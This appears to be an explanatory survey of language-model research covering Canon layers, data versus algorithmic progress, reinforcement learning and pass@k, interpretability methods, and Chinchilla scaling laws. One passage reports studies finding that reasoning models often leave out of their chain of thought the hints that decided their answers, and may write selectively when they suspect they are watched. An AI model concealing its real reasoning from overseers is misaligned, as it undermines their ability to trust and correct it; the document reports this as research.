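A transformer has to use attention even to find out which token came just before the current one. The first head in an induction circuit does exactly this. Canon layers, which *Physics of Language Models* names after the musical form, provide a shortcut. They add to each token's vector a weighted sum of the vectors at the current position and the three before it:

*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *w*₀⊙*h*ₜ + *w*₁⊙*h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂⊙*h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃⊙*h*ₜ₋₃

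Adding Canon layers at four places in every transformer block increases the number of parameters by at most 0.15% and, in an optimized implementation, makes each training step 2–3% longer.

Allen-Zhu first found that Canon layers helped small models trained on artificial tasks, roughly doubling the number of reasoning steps a model could handle. But in transformers with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, a typical size for academic research, the benefit was generally smaller than the variation between runs that differed only in their random starting values.

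The benefit of Canon layers became visible with at least ten times as many tokens and better data. Allen-Zhu compared eight pairs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and the model with Canon layers scored higher in every pair. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers matched the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 28% fewer training tokens. A null result from a small experiment may therefore mean only that the experiment was too noisy to detect an effect.

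These comparisons changed two things at once, because the models with Canon layers also applied position encoding to only a quarter of the numbers in each attention head. Some of the improvement could come from the second change or from the combination. The same doubt applies to the birth-year test with 4,000 background tokens, where accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters rose from 39.8% to 93.1%.

Canon layers also narrowed the gap between two recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet was better at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the 13 benchmarks. With them, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were nearly the same. Allen-Zhu concludes that Gated DeltaNet's extra mechanisms may have helped mostly by mixing information between neighbouring tokens. If so, an ablation without Canon layers would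 have measured the mechanisms' benefit correctly but suggested the wrong reason for it.

### Does architecture matter much?

When researchers match data, computation and tuning, modern architectures often perform about equally well. Allen-Zhu tested eight designs at 8 billion parameters, including the versions with Canon layers, and their averages on the 13 benchmarks ranged from 66.9 to 68.2. Training data and the details of the training procedure made a bigger difference. Nvidia reported that models of this size scored 3 points more when trained on its own dataset than on one rival dataset, and 7 points more than on another. Allen-Zhu's ordinary transformer scored 2.5 points above Nvidia's on ten shared benchmarks, and because the two models had the same data, size and number of tokens, the gap came from the training procedure.

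In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined seven model recipes with seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, to compare the effects of data and models over time. They measured each improvement by how much less computation was needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computation by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

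An influential estimate by Ho and colleagues is that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing known improvements one at a time from a small transformer. They found that most of the improvements increased efficiency by less than a factor of two.

They found one large exception, the switch from LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017, to transformers. To reach a loss of 5.3 nats, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer. To reach 4.4 nats, it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grows because the two losses fall at different rates. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*^(−*a*) for a transformer and *C*^(−*b*) for an LSTM, where *C* is the amount of computation, the factor saved grows as

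*C*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

With *b* equal to two-thirds of *a*, for example, every thousandfold increase in computation would make the transformer's advantage ten times larger.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to the amount of computation developers used in 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer and 3.7 to dividing computation better between model size and data. Smaller improvements bring the combined factor to 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on size, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

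This is a very long extrapolation, from models of at most 29 million parameters to runs that use roughly a hundred thousand times more computation. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might find better settings for LSTMs, which have had far less tuning at large sizes. The exact factors are therefore doubtful, but the measured growth from 7.9 to 29 doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

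The two sets of results are compatible. Patel and Han's comparison begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the switch to transformers, the change that Gundlach and colleagues credit most. Both studies find that later changes to the transformer saved little computation at small scale. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly notes that several published estimates agree that costs halve every six to eight months, but some measure the cost of training a model and another the cost of running one.

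Whether efficiency improves at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger models that split their layers into experts. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers.

The efficiency gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply either. Gundlach and colleagues would have predicted a combined factor of 21.7 from their individual ablations, but they measured 7.9. Patel and Han's figures of 12.0 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but the 2025 recipe and dataset together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15 times over six years. We therefore can't work out how much each improvement contributed to progress just by combining ablation results.

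Model improvements may also help more than these small experiments suggest. Patel and Han point out that many of them mainly stopped very large training runs from failing, which doesn't count as a saving at small scale. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that better data and a few scale-dependent changes could account for most of the measured progress. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), a researcher's blog post, reports signs that new architectures and optimizers have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

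Data ablations can also isolate a cause of a particular behaviour. Gan and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues removed repeated passages from the training data and retrained the models. Attacks that try to recover private text from a model became much less successful, so repetition had helped them succeed and was not just a sign of text that is easy to memorize.

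### What reinforcement learning adds

Post-training can also be the ingredient that changes. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, claims in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If that is right, 18 months of improvement came from post-training, mainly from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

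They often measure the difference with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts can still produce the solution if it is sampled enough times. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is 92%.

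Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each. As the number of attempts grew, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already produce, and can even narrow the range of problems it can solve.

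Training can make a model succeed more often on average while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

This result is plausible because reinforcement learning can't reward a model for correct solutions it never produces. Similarly, Tan and colleagues' adapter never learned the secret numbers that it had no chance of guessing. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* suggests that reinforcement learning began to work for language models because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed sometimes.

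But this argument limits only what a model can learn at the start. Once training has made some partial skills reliable, combinations of them that were extremely unlikely may become common enough to earn rewards. Allen-Zhu cites evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do, depending on the starting model and the length of training. A short experiment that finds no new abilities therefore doesn't rule out that longer training would produce some.

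Pass@*k* is also a flawed measure of ability when *k* is large. In a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Researchers have to check the reasoning as well as the answer to rule out lucky guesses. Models trained by reinforcement learning also tend to write longer chains of thought, so they tend to use more computation for the same number of attempts.

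Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. In principle, a model gives some probability to every text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. A model that improves from one success in a billion attempts to one in two has gained a new ability in practice, even if pass@*k* would be the same for a large enough *k*. Yue and colleagues' result is informative because the original models caught up within a feasible number of attempts.

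Controlled experiments show that some skills are hard to add after pretraining. Allen-Zhu describes a study in which a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics did not learn to correct mistakes. Training a small adapter did not fix this. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining, so he recommends including reasoning examples early in training. These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning rather than rewards, so they don't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning.

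### Predicting a component's effect before training with it

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. A theory of architecture would use the equations of a new component and a description of the data to predict how much the component would lower the loss. The prediction would have to come before the training run, because explaining a known result is easier than predicting it, as the two rival explanations of gates illustrate. The theory would also have to predict how the benefit changes with model size. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a component could make small models worse and large ones better, and developers who test only small models would reject it.

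Theory has had a few partial successes. It correctly predicted how the best learning rate changes with a model's width. Queiruga used his account of gates to design a new unit that multiplies three linear functions instead of two, and expected its error to fall as 1/*P*⁴. The measured exponent was about 3.5, higher than an ordinary gate's but below the predicted 4. He tested the unit only on a function of one variable.

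Allen-Zhu's experiments on artificial tasks have the best record of predicting results in large language models. Using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, he correctly predicted that Canon layers would help transformers and remove most of the difference between the two recurrent designs. But he extrapolated from experiments in which he had to build and train small models with each component, and he still can't calculate how large the benefit will be.

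For data, researchers can sometimes predict the loss of a mixture that nobody has trained on. Gan and colleagues describe a formula by Ye and colleagues (2024) for the loss on text of type *i*:

*L*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ exp(Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ)

Here *r*ⱼ is the share of source *j* in the training data, and *t*ᵢⱼ measures how that source affects the loss on text of type *i*, for example how computer code affects the loss on mathematics. Ye and colleagues estimated the constants from small training runs and did not derive them from any property of code or mathematics. The formula works because the shares vary smoothly, so a new mixture lies between ones that researchers have already tried. A new component usually doesn't lie between two old ones, so researchers can't estimate its effect in the same way.

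## What researchers find inside trained models

An ablation can show that a component helps without showing what the trained parameters do with it. To find that out, researchers look inside a trained model, where they can record every internal value for any prompt. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, reduces the task to asking what information the network contains and what information it uses. Recordings alone can answer only the first question. For example, a model's internal values may reveal which language a prompt is in even if the answer doesn't depend on the language. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change an internal value and see whether the answer changes.

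### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A natural first step is to examine neurons, the individual numbers that a feed-forward layer computes between its matrices. Researchers run many texts or images through the network, collect those that produce a neuron's highest values, and look for what they have in common. Often they have found no common feature. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it seems to have several unrelated meanings.

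Language models seemed no easier to interpret. In 2023 Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron values. These directions overlap slightly.

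### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent whether a text contains Hebrew (A), a DNA sequence (B) or legal language (C). It can give the three features directions that are 120° apart:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's output is the sum of the directions of all the features present. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of this output and the feature's direction, then replaces negative results with zero.

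| Features present | Layer's output | Dot products with A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the later layer recovers it exactly. When two are active, each halves the other's strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the later layer receives the same signal as when none are. Researchers call this effect interference.

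Superposition is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. The network could instead give A and B a neuron each and ignore C. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, ignoring C gives an average squared error of 0.01, while superposition gives 0.00015. If each is present in half of all inputs, the errors are 0.50 and 0.56, so ignoring C is better.

In this example, the first neuron responds to all three features, while the second is positive for DNA and negative for legal language. Neither neuron represents a single feature, so someone who looked only at individual neurons would find them confusing, even though each feature has its own direction.

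Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such arrangements. When they trained small networks to represent five features with two numbers, the networks kept only two features if all five were common, but arranged all five in a pentagon if they were rare. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains a similar case for general readers. Larger networks have much more room. GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 numbers each, and the dot product of two random directions in that space typically has a magnitude of only about 0.009, compared with 0.5 here. These experiments prove that superposition can happen, but not that it caused the cat-and-car neuron.

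### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they represent. In the example above, few texts contain more than one of the features, so nearly all the outputs other than zero lie on three rays, and anyone who plotted them would see the three directions. A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions in spaces too large to plot:

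1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the vector *x* that one of its layers produces for each token.
2. They train a small network to convert *x* into a much longer list of numbers, *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), and then back into a copy, *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.
3. The training minimizes |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term penalizes a poor copy, and the second pushes most of the numbers in *f* to zero.
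4. Each number in *f* is now a candidate feature, and the matching column of *D* is its direction. A person or another language model labels it by reading the texts in which it is most active.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues broke the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer down into more than 4,000 features. Many of these features responded to one recognizable thing, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences.

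In 2024 Anthropic used the method to find millions of features in one layer of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that when the researchers amplified this feature, the model brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This shows that the feature can influence what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, because the researchers raised it far above its normal level.

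A sparse autoencoder's copy of a layer's values also leaves out information the model uses. In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the layer's real values with the copy, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

### False positives and simpler rivals

The features depend on the length of *f* and the value of λ, which the researchers choose, and on the random starting values used in training. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, two sparse autoencoders that differed only in their starting values shared about 30% of their features. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* counts such disagreements among the main disappointments of the approach. If the features were the model's own units, we would expect repeated searches to find mostly the same ones.

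A more basic worry is that the method may find features where there are none. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and detected apparent activity in its brain. They wanted to show that making thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance can produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that several popular methods have the same weakness. Sparse autoencoders, probes (small classifiers that read a property from internal values) and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

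A sparse autoencoder can find a "Hebrew" feature in an untrained network with random weights, because Hebrew text already differs from English text in the input and random matrices tend to preserve such differences. Researchers who compared trained and random transformers found that the features of both got similar scores on the usual automated tests of interpretability. Some features of the trained models clearly reflected learned computation, but the overall scores couldn't show that. A good score therefore means little unless researchers also report the score for a random network.

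Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in practical use. *Methodological disaster zone* recounts that they did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests how well a method can detect a concept inside a model or steer the model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team tried to detect harmful requests and got better results from a simple probe on the model's raw internal values than from one on sparse autoencoder features, especially for requests unlike the training examples. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

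A probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept it has to detect, so another method can be worse at detection and still be useful for explanation. The trouble with unfamiliar requests is harder to excuse, because a feature that matched the model's own concept of harm should have worked on new examples at least as well as the probe did.

### How an attribution graph works

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from the prompt to its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method for tracing those steps. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reproducing the vector they are given.

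1. The researchers train transcoders for all the feed-forward layers. Each feature reads the token's vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. They substitute the transcoders for the feed-forward layers. This gives a replacement model, in which features do the work that neurons did.
3. The replacement model makes mistakes. For an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original in only half of cases. For the prompt they want to study, the researchers therefore add the difference between the real and predicted outputs at every layer, as an error term. They also copy the attention weights from the original model.
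4. With the attention weights fixed, the influence of one feature on another is its activity multiplied by a constant. A feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the input of the next feature. The program calculates these contributions for all active features and draws them as a graph that leads from the prompt to the answer.
5. The researchers remove weak connections, label the remaining features and group similar ones.
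6. They suppress or amplify some of these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The correction in step 3 guarantees that the adjusted replacement model gives the same answer as the original model on that prompt, so their agreement is not evidence that the graph is right. The graph shows the error terms as unlabeled points and doesn't explain any part of the answer that depends on them, which may be large. Only step 6 tests the account against the original model.

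Copying the attention weights also leaves them unexplained. A graph can show that information moved from "pond" to "bank" but not why "bank" attended to "pond". *See inside the black box?* (2025) notes that attention may be critical to how these models work, and that an expert needs several hours to trace the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### A sum and a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For the prompt "36+59=", they found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses features that respond to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

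The model seems to have memorized a small table for last digits and to estimate the rest of the sum. It does not look up the whole sum or add digit by digit and carry, the two methods considered so far. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that smaller models similarly handle a sum's size and its last digit separately.

The second example concerns whether a model, which writes one token at a time, plans a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line. The researchers gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Before it wrote any of that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Ameisen says in O'Reilly's *Generative AI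 in the Real World* that models often settle what they will say several tokens ahead and choose the current token accordingly.

The rhyme experiment is stronger evidence than the Golden Gate demonstration because it confirmed a prediction from the graph that changing one feature at the end of the first line would alter a whole later line. The result shows that, on this prompt, the model's choice of rhyme word affected the words before it.

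The researchers estimate that the method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. The prompts they couldn't explain may involve other kinds of computation, so the successes may not be typical. Suppressing a feature also can't show that nothing else matters. If two mechanisms can each produce the right answer, suppressing one may not change the answer, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using it.

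Studying a finished model also cannot show why training produced a mechanism. Nanda and colleagues could tell when their network's rotation method formed because they had saved copies of the network throughout training, and Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to find out what induction heads depend on. Nobody has done either for the addition paths in Haiku.

### Whether written reasoning matches the computation

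When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph shows nothing like this method. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to do addition separately, through whatever lowered its prediction error.

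A chain of thought can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input before the model answers, unlike an explanation written afterward. For some tasks, such as tracking five objects through a very long series of swaps, the model probably has to rely on it. The written steps are therefore more likely to reflect the real computation when a problem is too long for the layers to solve in one pass.

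On easier problems, models can leave out of their written reasoning what decided the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The experiment doesn't depend on interpreting features, so the doubts about sparse autoencoders don't affect it.

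In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth compares a chain of thought to a mathematics student's scrap paper, and says that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect they are being watched. The comparison is a good one because scrap paper often contains real working but may not record everything the student thought.

Gurnee and colleagues claimed in July 2026 that language models have a shared workspace of internal representations that many of a model's computations use and that the model can put into words. The idea resembles global workspace theory, which holds that people can report the information their brain makes widely available. If the claim is correct, we would expect models to describe some of their computation accurately and to have no access to the rest. The two paths for addition could be in the inaccessible part. But even a representation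 that a model could put into words may never appear in its chain of thought, as with the hints.

### Whether different models represent things alike

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that models are converging on a common representation of the world as they improve, even when some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If they are right, researchers may not have to start from scratch with every new model.

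Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models using pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures whose vectors were closest to it in an image model. They did the same for its caption in a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. If each list contains 10 of 1,000 candidates, two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours. Better language models overlapped more with image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

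In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that part of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Some measures compare the overall geometry of two sets of vectors. Their scores tend to rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated, because larger models use longer vectors, which have more ways to match by chance. The three researchers estimated this effect by shuffling the pairing between the two sets, which destroys any real correspondence, and then measuring the scores again. After they corrected for it, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The agreement about which items are neighbours remained, although the distances between neighbours did not match.

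The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which different models tend to group the same things together. This may help researchers recognize familiar features in a new model. But the models can still compute differently, since networks trained on modular addition learned different algorithms for it.

### The case for returning to neurons

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers in the field had misread their evidence. He writes that most neurons have one understandable function, and that researchers can study them directly without training a second network to untangle them.

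He starts with the cat-and-car neuron, which he thinks detects a V shape found in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. Almost any set of pictures has something in common if one looks hard enough, so a new description needs to predict how the neuron responds to other pictures. This one does fairly well. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it.

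Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layers to a poor architecture and weak tools for viewing neurons. With later improvements to the architecture and no change in model size or training data, he found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. This is his best evidence against superposition in that model, because a shortage of neurons can't have caused the problem if the same number was enough once the architecture improved. But the evidence comes from an image model, and language models may have many more features to represent.

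He proposes that neurons in language models acquire extra meanings through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from one meaning to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine features because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are related.

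In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The poles are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's value, which in a gated layer can have either sign. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating this as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the figures are not comparable. Cammarata's newer count of GPT-2 XL is a closer comparison, since the 1.7% figure came from the same model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. A looser standard could explain some of it, since a neuron may have one main meaning even if a short description predicts its values poorly.

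Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes reactions to Cammarata's essay that MIT Technology Review collected from other researchers. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

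Nanda's objection matters most for the 90% figure. If each new meaning only has to relate to an earlier one, a chain of small steps can connect meanings that have nothing in common, so "one main job" may exclude very little. Potts's description of the essay as a hunch was fair at the time, because the technical results on language models had not yet appeared.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are sparse (few of their activations matter), and that short descriptions fit them and help predict when they will fire. They used random directions as a baseline, the kind of control that the dead-salmon critics ask for. They also work at Goodfire, and Cammarata is one of them, so this isn't an independent check.

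In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from a programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the token's vector. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the token "John" more likely in both cases, although the two subjects look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

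In practical tests reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels gave the classifiers an advantage, as they did in the comparison with sparse autoencoders. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

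These results make it likely that earlier researchers underestimated how much they could learn from single neurons. They don't refute Hilton, because he and Cammarata are counting different things. Labeling every neuron is like defining every word in a book, in that the reader still has to work out what the sentences mean. Nanda makes a similar point in Hindustan Times, saying that a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The unexplained 2–4% is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and twice as many poles, which leaves between 66,000 and 131,000 poles unexplained.

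In experiments on stored facts, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so each can be understood separately, but no single neuron contains the fact.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field should still aim to understand networks completely, and points to progress on finding simpler circuits that match a model's behaviour more rigorously. One approach is to train transformers in which nearly all parameters are zero, so each neuron has few connections and the circuits are small enough to trace by hand. Such models need much more compute to train for the same performance, and a circuit found in one may not exist in ordinary models.

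## Measurements across model sizes: predictable loss, less predictable abilities

Developers want to know what a large training run will produce before they pay for it, so they train a series of smaller models and extrapolate. This works fairly well for the loss, which follows a simple formula, and much less well for scores on particular tasks.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss with a scaling law:

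L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues take it to be the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from the fit.

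Developers wanted the formula so they could divide a computing budget between model size and text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a model twice as large gets half as much text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more computation to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They attribute part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues kept the same for all runs. This made training on less text look worse than it was.

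"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice to train smaller models on more data by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using the same amount of computation. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

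The formula needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and repeated the fit.

| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

One of the lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The early stop also made the published confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

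The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the results of the other two methods in the 2022 paper. The corrected constants imply about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later found, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), that the published parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 under every interpretation. The practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has therefore held up better than the published formula.

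### What doubling the model does

With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Doubling N multiplies the second term by 2^(−0.3478), or 0.786. That term falls from 0.0815 to 0.0640, so the loss falls by 0.0175, or less than 1%. The original constants give almost the same decrease, 0.018. Halving the second term would take 7.3 times as many parameters.

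Doubling the text instead lowers the loss by 0.0168. The two gains are nearly equal, as we should expect if Chinchilla's ratio is close to the best one. If doubling the model helped much more than doubling the text, a larger model trained on less text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute.

### How developers use scaling laws now

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they therefore often train small models on far more text than this ratio would require. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

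The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.022 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Chinchilla has a lower loss and needed about 18% less computation to train, but it has almost nine times as many parameters, so generating each token takes almost nine times as much computation. These figures are rough, because 15 trillion tokens is about 30 times as many as in the largest training run used to fit the formula.

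Developers also use small runs to compare architectures and choose training data. Gan and colleagues describe BiMix, a formula that predicts the loss on each source of text from that source's share of the data and the length of training. Another method, RegMix, relies only on the ranking of different mixtures of sources, which it assumes is the same in small and large models.

Such a law may fit its data well and still be unreliable beyond them. Suppose two formulas for the loss are 1.8 + 1.2*x*^(−0.30) and 1.7 + 1.3*x*^(−0.26), where *x* is the amount of computation. For *x* between 1 and 100, they differ by at most about 0.015, little more than the variation between repeated runs in Shazeer's experiments. But the first formula reaches a loss of 1.85 at about *x* = 40,000, and the second reaches it at about 4,000. The curves are so flat there that a small difference in loss corresponds to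 a tenfold difference in computation.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in four published series of models, including Llama 3. For each series, they took the standard method's fit and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the series.

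Part of this disagreement comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2–180% above the minimum. But a better search would not remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei proved that two fits were within 1% of the best possible one, yet the two disagreed by a factor of 75. They recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from nearly optimal fits instead of a single curve.

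### Why a power law?

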